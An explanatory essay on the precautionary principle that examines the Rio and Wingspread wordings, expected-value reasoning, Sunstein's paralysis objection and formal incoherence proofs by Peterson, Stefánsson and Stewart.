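# Can a precautionary principle be coherent without being trivial?

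## What does the precautionary principle say, and what would it have to add to ordinary risk weighing?

A precautionary principle is any rule that calls for precaution against a serious possible harm before science has established the harm. It is usually summarized as "better safe than sorry", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The idea became prominent in environmental policy in the 1980s. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea adopted a version of it to control pollution, and governments have since written it into agreements on biodiversity, fisheries and climate change. Supporters point to cases where regulators acted too late. For example, regulators long disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time somebody had, much of the damage could no longer be prevented.

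It has proved hard to turn that proverb into a usable rule. Critics argue that a version strong enough to require action contradicts itself, and that a version weak enough to be consistent adds nothing to what sensible people already do. The philosopher Daniel Steel, who defends the principle, calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the principle requires and what people would do without it.

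### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

Most of the debate goes back to two short texts. The first, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), commits states to apply a "precautionary approach" widely, as far as their capabilities allow. More specifically, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

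The other text comes from a meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. The 32 participants included treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they complained that existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left the victims to prove the damage. Their statement calls for precautionary measures whenever "an activity raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It also demands an open and democratic process and consideration of all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

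The philosophers Per Sandin and Neil Manson found a common structure in precautionary rules, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst calls it a tripod. A harm condition sets how bad the possible harm must be, and a knowledge condition sets how strong the evidence linking the activity to that harm must be. When a case meets both, the rule prescribes a remedy. The two texts specify these three parts differently.

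| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any harm to human health or the environment |
| Knowledge condition | A threat, without full scientific certainty | A threat, with some causal links not fully established |
| Remedy | No postponing of cost-effective measures because of uncertainty | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |

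The Wingspread harm condition has no lower limit, so even a threat of mild skin rashes would meet it as worded. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats this missing limit and the reversed burden of proof as the marks of a strong version. Rio has a limit, but it is vague. Manson, reviewing Steel's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, observes that Steel seems to use "irreversible" for damage that takes a long time to mend, and asks how long is too long.

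Neither text sets a minimum level of evidence. Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues (1998), in *The Precautionary Principle*, published the Wingspread Statement with a fact sheet that does suggest one. Under this standard, which is much stricter than the Statement itself, people should act when "substantial scientific evidence of any kind" gives good reason to believe that something may be harmful. But Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that the more evidence the rule requires before it applies, the less useful it is in the uncertain cases for which people wanted it.

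Wingspread and Rio differ most in the remedy. Wingspread calls for precautionary measures, whereas Rio only rules out one reason for not taking them. Turner and Hartzell argue that a government that takes no precautions still complies with Rio so long as it does not cite scientific uncertainty as its justification. Trouwborst, in *Third Leg of the Tripod*, reads Rio's wording as a duty to act. He argues that forbidding delay presupposes that the measures are due, and he notes that nearly all the legal instruments he reviewed use words like "shall" and "must" rather than "may". He grants that Rio's Principle 15, with its "triple negative", seems to allow other reasons for inaction, such as economic ones. His case is stronger as an account of how states and courts treat the precautionary principle than as a reading of Rio's text.

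Critics take Rio, read narrowly, as the model of a weak version, which holds only that scientific uncertainty is no reason for inaction against a serious threat. A strong version requires precaution whenever there is a plausible threat of serious harm. Wingspread is the standard example, although it goes further because it doesn't require the harm to be serious.

### Expected value and cost-benefit analysis

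The rival to all this is the weighing of risks by expected value, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to license a new pesticide. If the pesticide is harmless, the region gains $10 million. If it poisons the groundwater, the region loses $500 million. Refusing the licence leaves everything as it is, which counts as zero. With a 1% chance of poisoning, the expected value of licensing, in millions, is

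0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 9.9 − 5 = 4.9,

so the regulator should grant the licence. With a 3% chance it is 9.7 − 15 = −5.3, and the regulator should refuse. The two options tie at a probability of 10/510, or just under 2%. This is the break-even probability, the point at which expected value is indifferent between acting and taking the precaution.

A regulator who simply follows expected value rejects the pesticide even at a 3% chance of harm, without requiring proof that it is harmful. Ordinary risk weighing therefore already includes a good deal of precaution, and anyone who proposes a special principle has to explain what it would add.

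Cost-benefit analysis applies expected value by measuring outcomes in money. Analysts estimate what people would pay for each benefit or accept as compensation for each harm, including effects on human lives and landscapes. They weight these amounts by probability and recommend the option with the highest expected net benefit. In the United States, Ronald Reagan made such an analysis mandatory for new federal regulations in February 1981.

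Expected value can measure how bad a loss is in terms other than money, though. If a loss of $500 million would ruin the region, it might be four times as bad as the dollar figure suggests. Replacing −500 with −2,000 gives licensing at a 1% risk an expected value of 9.9 − 20 = −10.1. A regulator following expected value would now refuse, where the cost-benefit analyst would have said yes. A precautionary principle can therefore disagree with cost-benefit analysis, as many of its supporters want, and still agree with expected value in every case.

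### When the probabilities are missing

The calculation needs the 1% or the 3% from somewhere. Insurers know from long records how often cars crash and houses burn. No such record exists for the escape of genetically modified salmon from fish farms, one of the cases that Turner and Hartzell mention. Where people can list the possible outcomes but have no single justified probability to attach to them, they face deep uncertainty. (If they cannot even list the outcomes, decision theorists speak of ignorance.)

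Deep uncertainty is narrower than the "lack of full scientific certainty" in the Rio text. A regulator with a well-founded estimate of a 3% chance that the pesticide is harmful lacks full certainty, but can still use expected value to decide. The case for another rule is strongest when there is no such estimate. Even then it is open to dispute, because the regulator can always treat the outcomes as equally likely and calculate expected value anyway. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson considers this a fallacy that creates an illusion of control over a situation nobody understands.

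The best-known rule that needs no probabilities is maximin, which selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. At worst, refusing the pesticide yields zero and licensing it yields −500, so a regulator who follows maximin refuses. The rule ignores the likelihood of poisoning, which is both its attraction and its weakness. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 in the better scenario and 6 in the worse, while another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is one unit better. But if the better scenario had a probability of 99%, the expected values would be 6.99 and 14.9, and hardly anyone would choose the first option.

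Maximin is also not the only candidate. In an example from Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be needless because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. Suppose the death of the lake counts as −12 and the additive's harm to land animals as −5. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst result is then −12, whereas adding iron acetate could lead to both harms, a total of −17. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each option's result with the best result available in the same circumstances, and favours the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Leaving the lake alone could fall short by 7, if the additive would have saved it, while adding iron acetate could fall short by at most 5, the harm to land animals. Minimax regret therefore favours adding it. Hansson thinks that leaving the lake alone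 is the precautionary choice, while Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke defend minimax regret as the better form of the principle, and the instruction to take precautions does not settle which view is right.

### Three jobs for one principle

Maximin is a rule for choosing between options, and most people who invoke a precautionary principle seem to have such a rule in mind. The principle can also constrain which decision rules people may use. Steel reads the core of Rio as a constraint of this kind, under which decision makers should avoid rules that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. This constraint does not settle whether to license the pesticide, but it counts against an agency policy of never restricting a product until a full cost-benefit analysis is complete, since missing probabilities could delay that analysis indefinitely.

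The principle's remaining role is in how evidence is handled before risks are weighed. Toxicologists often estimate a safe human dose by dividing a dose that animals tolerated, usually by 100, to allow for what they do not know. A related proposal is that regulators should prefer false alarms to missed dangers, even though scientists seeking the truth tend to set their standards the opposite way.

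One principle can do all these jobs, and Steel thinks it should. Manson objects in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that the same harm would then count two or three times. Scientists applying the principle would be quicker to rate a genetically modified crop as dangerous, and regulators would then judge their report by a precautionary rule they had chosen under a policy that already favoured precaution. The worry is fair, but it applies only if nobody adjusts one stage for the precaution already applied at another.

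### The dilemma, step by step

With these distinctions in hand, the objection as Steel reports it comes to this:

1. A precautionary principle is either strong, so that a plausible threat of serious harm is enough to require precaution, or weak, so that it only excludes scientific uncertainty as a reason for inaction against a serious threat.
2. Precautions carry plausible threats of serious harm themselves. A strong version therefore often forbids the precaution that it requires, and is incoherent.
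3. No reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. A weak version therefore excludes nothing that a reasonable person would defend, and is trivial.
4. Every precautionary principle is therefore incoherent or trivial.

Sunstein made the second step famous in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) by claiming that the strong version of the principle is "literally paralyzing". Boyer-Kassem notes in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) that the third step is also a common complaint.

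The first step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A rule might require precaution only against catastrophe, or only once the evidence reaches some threshold, and such a rule would not obviously share the faults of either extreme. The critic has to show that every intermediate rule shares the faults of one or the other. Turner and Hartzell suspect something close to this. They revised the Wingspread wording several times and found that each gain in precision made it less plausible. Repeated failure with one text is a bad sign, but it does not prove that no wording could succeed.

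### Three ways of being empty

"Trivial" covers more than one complaint, and the differences matter because an answer to one of them may leave the others standing.

A version of the principle is truistic if it states what nobody denies. This is the charge in the third step above. But officials and companies often cited the lack of proof as a reason to leave a hazard alone, so some people did deny what the principle states. If those officials had followed expected value, however, they would have acted on a 3% chance of disaster without waiting for proof, even without a precautionary principle. This history is therefore no reply to the charge that the principle is redundant, meaning that it always agrees with expected value.

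A version of the principle is indeterminate if it gives no verdict, and even a very demanding rule can have this fault. Under the Wingspread wording, "precautionary measures" might mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, or planning to repair it afterwards. A genetically modified crop might feed hungry people but damage the surrounding ecosystem, in which case concern for health is a reason to plant it and concern for the environment is a reason not to. Turner and Hartzell call Rio's "cost-effective" a "fudge word", since finding out which measure is cost-effective seems to require the very causal knowledge that is missing when the principle applies. Sharper definitions can cure indeterminacy, but they may also reveal that the sharpened rule is redundant.

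One test detects all of these faults. A version of the precautionary principle has substance if, in some realistic case, it gives a definite verdict that expected value does not, either because expected value favors a different choice or because nobody has a justified probability to use in calculating it. A constraint on decision rules, or a standard of evidence, passes if adopting it would change people's final decisions. The test is fair to the principle's defenders. Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* describes some, including Steel, who understand the principle as a rule for cautious choices that can conflict with cost-benefit analysis and standard decision theory.

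A rule can pass the test without being a good one. Maximin passes because it rules out the pesticide at a 1% risk, even though licensing it has the higher expected value. But maximin would also rule out the pesticide at a risk of one in a billion, and the region would then give up $10 million to avoid an expected loss of fifty cents.

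## Why do strong versions seem to forbid the precautions they require?

Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle gives regulators no guidance. A rule that required giving up $10 million to avoid an expected loss of fifty cents would be wasteful, but regulators could at least follow it. Critics often say that a society guarding against every remote risk would impoverish itself. Sunstein largely agrees, but he adds that impoverishment is itself a threat of serious harm, so the principle should also require precautions against it, which would mean regulating less. In *Precautions & nature* (2008), he writes that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates".

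Precautions can do harm in ways other than causing poverty. A restriction may deprive people of something that would have saved lives, as when long testing keeps an effective drug from patients who need it. It may also push people towards a dangerous substitute. A country that gives up nuclear power may well burn more coal, which contributes to global warming. Sunstein thinks regulation usually involves lost benefits and dangerous substitutes.

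### Arsenic in drinking water

His argument is easiest to check on a case with numbers. In 2001 George W. Bush's new administration had to decide how much arsenic to allow in American drinking water. The existing limit was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration had sought to lower it to 10. Scientists disagreed about the danger of low doses. The worst estimate was that the old limit would kill more than a hundred people a year, while the most optimistic was that the new limit would save only five. Meeting the new limit would cost over $200 million a year.

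Suppose a strong version counts a harm as serious if it would kill, say, ten or more people a year. Suppose also that the evidence is good enough when reasonable experts find the threat plausible, even if others dispute it. The rule then forbids any option that meets both conditions.

Keeping the old limit meets them, since it might kill more than a hundred people a year, so the rule forbids it. Most supporters would stop there and conclude that the principle favors the stricter limit. But the stricter limit has to pass the same test. Some economists believe that expensive regulation costs lives because it makes people poorer. One estimate puts the rate at one death for every $7.25 million spent, and another at one for every $15 million. At those rates, the number of deaths a year from spending $200 million would be

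200 ÷ 7.25 ≈ 28, or 200 ÷ 15 ≈ 13.

Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), described another danger. In parts of the West and Midwest, where natural arsenic could exceed 700 parts per billion, the cost of treatment had forced water companies to close. People had then dug wells whose water was worse than what the companies had supplied. The stricter limit therefore also meets both conditions, so the rule forbids it. The rule might well forbid a compromise at 20 parts per billion on both grounds, because that limit would leave more arsenic in the water than the stricter one and still cost a great deal.

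The link between regulatory spending and deaths is controversial, and Sunstein doesn't endorse either figure. His argument doesn't depend on either, because a strong version requires regulators to act on plausible threats before such controversies are settled. A regulator who maximizes expected value avoids this difficulty. Counting only lives, they would adopt the stricter limit if they expected it to save 50 people and kill 13, but not if they expected it to save 5 and kill 28.

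### A contradiction or a side effect?

Precautions are well known to have side effects. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener edited a book about such trade-offs, *Risk versus Risk* (1995). Sunstein's charge is stronger than this. A law that simply capped arsenic at 10 parts per billion might lead people to use worse wells, but it would still be clear what the law required.

A side effect turns into a contradiction only if the rule covers regulation as well as the activities that regulators restrict, and the harm from the restriction is grave and plausible enough to meet the rule's own conditions. Every other option must also violate the rule, since otherwise regulators could choose one that doesn't. Sunstein mentions solar power as a possible alternative to nuclear power and coal, though in 2003 he thought that feasibility and expense stood in the way. Solar power has become much cheaper since,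 so a conflict of this kind need not be permanent.

The trouble therefore comes from the wording of a strong version together with the facts about the available options, since the wording is not contradictory in itself. Sunstein has to show that such facts are common, and he does this by going through cases, including new drugs, genetically modified crops and naval exercises that may harm whales. The decision theorist Martin Peterson has instead tried to give formal proofs.

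The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm made a similar charge in 2002, which they called the "paradox of precaution". If the principle requires delaying a new treatment that might be harmful, patients whom the treatment would have saved will die, so the principle also forbids its own application. They were criticizing a very strong version that called for measures such as a moratorium even where the causal link was weak and the harm unlikely. Almost any delay in medicine would meet such loose conditions.

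Sandin replied that the paradox disappears once people read the principle in context. In his example, which Steel discusses, surgeons give patients antibiotics as a precaution against infection. The antibiotics may also help resistant bacteria evolve, but they are not a precaution against that. On this view, the principle therefore does not give conflicting instructions about the antibiotics, and Harris and Holm mistook a side effect for a contradiction.

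Steel does not think that this rescues the principle. Resistance is a serious and plausible harm, and he sees no reason to ignore it when deciding how surgeons should prescribe. Sandin's appeal to context might instead mean that the answer depends on how broadly the question is framed, since giving antibiotics to one patient could be wise even if giving them to every such patient is not. But that is true of decision rules in general. The critics' complaint is that the precautionary principle gives conflicting answers to a single question. Applied only to general practice, it would recommend antibiotics because of infection and oppose them because of resistance. Sandin is right that every precaution is against something in particular, but this does not settle which danger the surgeon should guard against.

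### Why the conflict is easy to miss

If strong versions forbid everything, it is odd that so many people find them useful. Sunstein argues that people apply the principle to one danger and overlook the others, and he draws on psychology to show why.

People mind losses more than they value equal gains. In experiments, participants who had received a coffee mug or a chocolate bar valued it far more than participants who had not. People tend to see a new hazard as a loss and the lives that a forbidden technology might have saved as a forgone gain, which attracts much less attention. Many people also assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human interference, but by one count, human sources account for only 25 of the 1,265 cancer deaths that ionizing radiation causes in England each year.

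Vivid dangers also distract people from less vivid ones. The accident at Three Mile Island made many Americans afraid of nuclear power, but it takes some reasoning to see that strict nuclear regulation could lead people to use a worse energy source. When a danger is frightening enough, people may barely consider its probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked participants what they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty. The median answer was $1 when the chance of the penalty was 1%, and $18 when it was 99%. For a painful but not dangerous electric shock, the median answers were $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%.

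Sunstein gives most weight to people's habit of treating one problem in isolation. In computer simulations by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, participants tried to help a poor region by adding cattle and failed to foresee overgrazing. Something similar happened in New York in 1993, when parents demanded that schools remove their asbestos, although a child's risk of cancer from it was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. The removal closed schools for weeks, and parents turned against it once they had to cope with the closures.

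This evidence explains how people could overlook a contradiction, but it doesn't show that there is one. Some biases also favor too little caution. Sunstein grants that officials can be short-sighted and that people are often unrealistically optimistic, so a precautionary principle might do some good by correcting these faults. He replies that the same values are often at stake on both sides, as health is in the testing of new drugs. A general call for caution therefore doesn't tell anyone which way to correct.

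### Catastrophes and Pascal's wager

A defender might say that arsenic limits are the wrong kind of case. If the principle applied only to catastrophes, most precautions would not do enough harm to fall under it. Manson examined such a rule, which he called the catastrophe principle. Its harm condition is catastrophe and its knowledge condition is bare possibility, so people must take the precaution whenever nobody can rule out that an activity will end in catastrophe.

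Manson compared this rule with the wager of the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal. On Turner and Hartzell's account, Pascal recommends Christian belief as a kind of precaution, because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering and the mere possibility of so great a harm is reason enough to believe. The well-known reply is that many other gods are possible. For all anyone knows, God rewards people who fit their beliefs to the evidence and punishes people who believe in order to stay safe. Belief might then lead to eternal suffering, and by the same reasoning people should not believe.

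Deep cuts in carbon emissions might conceivably cause an economic collapse, which might cause a nuclear war. This is far-fetched, but the catastrophe principle requires only that a catastrophe be possible, so it forbids the cuts as well as the emissions. A defender could remove the contradiction by exempting precautions that might themselves be catastrophic. But any precaution might conceivably be catastrophic, so the rule would never require anything.

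Turner and Hartzell accept Manson's objection but note that it refutes only one version of the principle, the catastrophe principle, which has the weakest possible knowledge condition. The Wingspread wording seems to avoid the objection. They still cite it as an example of their trade-off between precision and plausibility, but it does not quite support their claim. The catastrophe principle fails because it requires so little evidence, and a rule could be just as precise while requiring more.

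### Raising the standard of evidence

The obvious way to fix this problem is to require a minimum level of evidence before the principle applies. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* quotes a version that applies where a "scientifically plausible mechanism" connects an activity to a catastrophe. That requirement excludes Manson's vengeful god, and probably the chain from emission cuts to nuclear war.

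Steel objects that a threshold can't guarantee consistency, because the harm from a precaution may also meet it. Sunstein discusses an asbestos ban that supports this objection. In 1989 the EPA prohibited most products containing asbestos. A federal appeals court that reviewed the ban in 1991 observed that many of the likely substitutes had "known carcinogenic effects". A threshold of evidence cannot exclude a harm that is already known. A regulator could distinguish asbestos from its substitutes by how many cancers each would cause, but that requires comparing the harms. Nuclear power and coal pose the same problem even for a rule that covers only catastrophes, because a reactor disaster and dangerous warming both have plausible mechanisms.

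A threshold can still remove some conflicts. If the arsenic rule disregarded the disputed link between spending and deaths, one objection to the stricter limit would no longer apply, although the objection about wells would remain. Steel shows that conflicts can remain despite a threshold, but not how many do. A defender could set the threshold high enough to avoid nearly all of them, but that would create the problem in uncertain cases that Turner and Hartzell pointed out.

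### Duties and proportionate responses

Another repair relies on the common view that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, as murder is worse than failing to rescue someone. A company that releases a toxic chemical does harm, while a government that restricts the chemical seems only to give up its benefits. If the duty not to harm outweighs the duty to help, the principle favors the restriction.

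Steel replies that regulating is also something a government does. Any harm from the regulation therefore falls under the government's duty not to harm, while protecting the public from the chemical falls under its weaker duty to help. European limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen found in foods such as peanut butter, show how governments can cause harm by regulating. According to Sunstein, analysts expected the limits to prevent one death a year in the European Union, while World Bank economists estimated that they would reduce African exports of cereals, dried fruits and nuts to the EU by 64%.

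A defender could avoid this reply by applying the principle to companies instead of governments. A company can always comply by selling nothing dangerous, so a rule could consistently stop the makers of both asbestos and carcinogenic substitutes. But if there were no safe substitute, buildings would go without insulation, and the rule would not account for any resulting harm. It would also do little about arsenic that occurs naturally in water, because no company is responsible for it.

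The last quick repair is to ask for proportionate precautions. Regulators can require labels, fund research or lower a permitted dose, though critics sometimes write as if precaution always meant a ban. Steel regards proportionality as the key to answering the charge of incoherence, but he thinks that a bare appeal to it is not enough. The contradiction arises whenever the recommended measure, even one milder than a ban, has side effects serious enough to trigger the principle again. Telling a regulator that the response to arsenic should match the danger does not settle whether a limit of 20 parts per billion is proportionate, or how the deaths it would prevent compare with those it might cause. Steel tries to fill this gap with a more exact account of proportionality.

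### Final orders and reasons

Sunstein treats the principle as conclusively forbidding any option that meets its conditions. A defender can instead read it as giving reasons, which stronger reasons may outweigh. The danger of arsenic is then a reason to tighten the limit, and the closure of water companies is a reason not to. These reasons conflict without contradicting each other, just as someone can have made two promises but be able to keep only one. On this reading, however, the principle no longer decides the case by itself.

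The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two proposals that leave room for this kind of judgment. David Resnik's version asks for "reasonable measures" against plausible and serious threats, and he expects such measures to be effective, proportional and cost-effective, among other things. Sandin has suggested that people should do what a cautious agent would do in the circumstances, and a cautious agent is unlikely to both ban and permit the same thing. Both versions avoid paralysis, but only because they leave the choice between the arsenic and the wells entirely to judgments about what is "reasonable" or "cautious".

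Sunstein accepts that defenders can amend the principle so that it no longer paralyzes decision-making. He warns that it then becomes much less distinctive and increasingly resembles an effort to weigh the health benefits of regulation against the harm it does to health.

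## Can the incoherence be proved?

Sunstein's charge depends on which options are available. A proof that didn't depend on this would be harder to answer. Peterson (2006) claims to give two such proofs in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. He proposes several conditions that reasonable rules for rational decisions should satisfy, and argues that no version of the precautionary principle satisfies them all when a decision may lead to what he calls fatal outcomes.

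Since supporters disagree about the wording, Peterson looks for modest rules that he thinks all of them must accept. If the full principle implies an unacceptable rule, the principle is unacceptable too. He needs few assumptions to state his modest rules. Each option's outcome depends on how the world turns out, and a decision maker can rank outcomes by how good and how likely they are, without putting numbers on either. Outcomes below some cut-off count as fatal, or catastrophic. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* gives the example of a pesticide that might improve the crops, or might improve them and also kill 1,000 people a year in the Netherlands. The percentages below are only meant to make the proofs easier to follow.

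### Two catastrophes of different size

Peterson's first theorem concerns a rule with two clauses. If one option is more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, people should prefer the other. If the two are equally likely to lead to one, people should be indifferent. According to the theorem, this rule conflicts with a condition Peterson calls covariance, under which an option gets better, other things being equal, as its bad outcomes become less likely.

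Suppose p is an accident that kills 1,000 people and q is one that kills 10,000. There are two ways of running a chemical plant, X and Y, and three ways the world might turn out.

| Probability | Outcome of X | Outcome of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | No accident | No accident |
| 7% | p (1,000 deaths) | q (10,000 deaths) |
| 3% | q (10,000 deaths) | p (1,000 deaths) |

The contradiction follows in four steps:

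1. The chance of a catastrophe is 7% + 3% = 10% with X, and 3% + 7% = 10% with Y.
2. The rule therefore treats X and Y alike, so both are acceptable.
3. Exchanging p and q in Y turns it into X. The exchange cuts the chance of the worse accident from 7% to 3%, so by covariance X is better, and Y is not acceptable when X is available.
4. Y is therefore both acceptable and unacceptable.

Covariance is clearly right about this case. The expected number of deaths is 70 + 300 = 370 with X and 30 + 700 = 730 with Y.

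Peterson's proof also assumed that people can rank all the options in a consistent order, and that nobody should prefer an option to one that does at least as well however the world turns out (dominance). Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the rule and covariance produce the contradiction without either assumption.

The problem is the clause about equal chances, which takes into account only the total chance of catastrophe, not how bad each catastrophe would be. It would also make people indifferent between two policies with the same chance of catastrophe, even if one otherwise brought prosperity and the other poverty. It is hard to see why a supporter of precaution would want this, and Stewart concedes in a footnote that a supporter might drop the clause and appeal to other considerations when the chances are equal.

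Without that clause the contradiction disappears. The rest of the rule does not rank X against Y, so covariance can rank X above Y without conflict. No other exchange produces a contradiction either. Exchanging two catastrophes, or two ordinary outcomes, leaves the total chance of catastrophe unchanged, so the rule does not rank the options. Making a catastrophe less likely by exchanging it with an ordinary outcome lowers that total, which the rule also recommends.

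The shortened rule is still crude. If the chance of the smaller accident with X rose from 7% to 7.1%, the total would be 10.1%, and the rule would select Y, even though Y has nearly twice as many expected deaths. That is a good reason to reject the rule, but it is not a contradiction.

### Trading risk for ordinary gains

Peterson's second theorem concerns a more careful rule, which this section will call the difference rule. Under this rule, people should prefer the option less likely to lead to catastrophe if the catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough to count as "sufficient", a word Peterson deliberately leaves vague. He thought that no advocate of the precautionary principle could reasonably reject a rule this weak, and Steel accepts that his own version of the principle implies it.

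The rule conflicts with the Archimedean condition, the assumption that some gain in ordinary outcomes can make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe. This condition resembles an assumption of the same name in expected utility theory, and people seem to rely on it all the time. One example in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* is research on artificial intelligence, which most people endorse for the sake of safer roads and better medical diagnoses, even when they know that scholars have warned of catastrophe.

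Peterson's version of the condition requires an exact balance. Suppose four outcomes worth +10, +5, −5 and −10 are equally likely, and only the last is catastrophic. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the expected value by 0.5. Moving ten points from −10 to −5 raises it by 0.5, cancelling the loss. Peterson assumes that some reduction in the chance of catastrophe will always cancel such a loss exactly, even where nobody has numbers.

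Steel objects to the word "precisely". He imagines a decision maker who can only sort outcomes into excellent, good, poor and catastrophic, and the evidence for them into strong, some, minimal and merely possible. Steel asks how much more credible catastrophe would have to become, relative to a poor outcome, to exactly offset a shift from good to excellent. He thinks any answer would be arbitrary, because it would require measurements the decision maker doesn't have. Boyer-Kassem suggests that Peterson could reply by appealing to the finer distinctions a better-informed person would make, but doubts that this works in every case.

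Stefánsson gave a simpler answer, which Stewart later took further. The proof doesn't need an exact balance. Someone may be unable to name the pay rise that would exactly make up for an extra hour of commuting and still be sure that double pay would be enough. Stefánsson therefore requires only that the gain at least make up for the added risk. Stewart requires only that the riskier option be acceptable, and only for a single pair of options. The following pair would do.

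| | Catastrophe | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Y | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Y doubles the chance of catastrophe but makes an excellent outcome almost certain. If good counts as 0, excellent as 1 and catastrophe as −C, the expected values are 0.01 − 0.01C for X and 0.97 − 0.02C for Y. Y's expected value is therefore at least as high as X's as long as C is no more than 96, meaning that the fall from good to catastrophe is at most 96 times as large as the rise from good to excellent.

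If 2% counts as sufficiently more likely than 1%, the difference rule excludes Y. This contradicts Stewart's condition that Y is acceptable in at least one pair like this one. Again, the proof needs neither dominance nor a complete ranking. Stewart calls the result a conflict between precautionary reasoning and reasoning about trade-offs.

The proof is this short because Stewart's condition comes close to denying the difference rule. The condition is weak in that it concerns only one pair of options, but it requires that ordinary gains make up for an increase in risk that is already "sufficient". A supporter could reject this requirement and say that ordinary gains can justify raising the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 1.5%, but not to 2%. They would then accept some trade-offs and keep the difference rule.

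### Small steps that add up

Stefánsson's first result rules out this compromise. Suppose that an increase of one percentage point is sufficient and anything smaller is not, and add a third option Z between the other two, with a 1.5% chance of catastrophe, a 49.5% chance of a good outcome and a 49% chance of an excellent one. The difference rule does not rank X against Z, or Z against Y, because each step adds only half a point of risk. Suppose also that the gain makes up for the added risk at each step. Z is then at least as good as X, and Y is at least as good as Z, so Y should be at least as good as X. But the chance of catastrophe is a full point higher in Y than in X, so the difference rule ranks X above Y.

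This argument relies on transitivity, the requirement that if Y is at least as good as Z and Z is at least as good as X, then Y is at least as good as X. Few decision theorists reject it. According to one influential argument, someone with circular preferences could be led to pay a little for each exchange and end up with what they started with. Some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, reject transitivity, but a supporter of the precautionary principle would need a strong reason to do the same.

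The proof also relies on the steps adding up. If the tolerable increase shrank each time, from 0.4 of a point to 0.2, 0.1 and so on, the total would never reach 0.8, and the difference rule would never apply. Stefánsson's informal condition requires each increase to be more than negligible, which seems to rule out such a series. He also assumes that the chance of catastrophe can always increase by a sufficient amount unless the catastrophe is already almost certain. He considers this assumption innocent but says it would be worth examining whether someone could resist the result by denying it.

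A more natural response is to set a fixed ceiling, which can be called the threshold rule. It says that people should prefer an option whose chance of catastrophe is below some level, say 5%, to one whose chance is above it, if the catastrophes are equally bad. This rule is independent of the difference rule. It ranks a 4.9% risk as better than a 5.1% risk, although the gap is too small to trigger the difference rule, and it doesn't rank risks of 6% and 9%, although the difference rule does. Stefánsson points out that Peterson was therefore too quick to say that no advocate of the precautionary principle could reject the difference rule.

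The threshold rule is compatible with transitivity. It also allows trade-offs, except that no gain can justify crossing the ceiling from exactly 5%. Stefánsson sets that case aside and shows that the rule violates a different condition. If one plan is at least as good as another in each of its separate parts, and the parts do not affect each other, it should be at least as good overall. Two chemicals might each keep the risk under 5% but together push it over, so the rule could approve each separately and reject them together. Stefánsson grants that this may not be an inconsistency in most senses of the word.

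Boyer-Kassem (2019), in *Comment*, challenges the scope of Stefánsson's results using judgment aggregation theory, which studies how a group should combine its members' opinions on connected questions. A well-known problem in that field resembles the one about the chemicals. Suppose one expert would approve both chemicals together, a second would approve only A, and a third only B. Each expert is consistent, but a majority approves A, a majority approves B, and a majority rejects the pair. A group can therefore approve each chemical and reject the pair without following any precautionary rule. However, a single planner has no votes to combine and would still have to explain why two acceptable chemicals make an unacceptable pair.

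### Does the proof apply when little is known?

Boyer-Kassem had already raised three objections to Peterson in 2017. One was that the theorem leaves out the cases that matter most. It compares the outcomes of different options, so it applies only when someone can list them. But Andy Stirling and David Gee think the principle has a decisive role when nobody can. When people first chose chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants, for example, nobody listed a hole in the ozone layer as a possible outcome.

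Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, maintains that he can answer each objection. On this point, he replies that the theorem assumes only that likelihoods and outcomes have some order, which further information might reveal, and nothing about what the decision maker knows. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, accepts this for likelihoods but denies that more information would always enable people to rank outcomes by value.

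Even Peterson's assumption that any two events can be compared in likelihood is stronger than the theorem needs. Stewart allows some pairs to be incomparable. This could happen if there are several rival models, each with its own probabilities, and one event counts as more likely than another only if every model gives it a higher probability. Even if the models put the chance of catastrophe with X anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, Y would still count as riskier if each model put the chance twice as high with Y. The difference rule does not apply where the models disagree, but a contradiction needs only one pair of options on which they agree, so deep uncertainty does not protect the rule.

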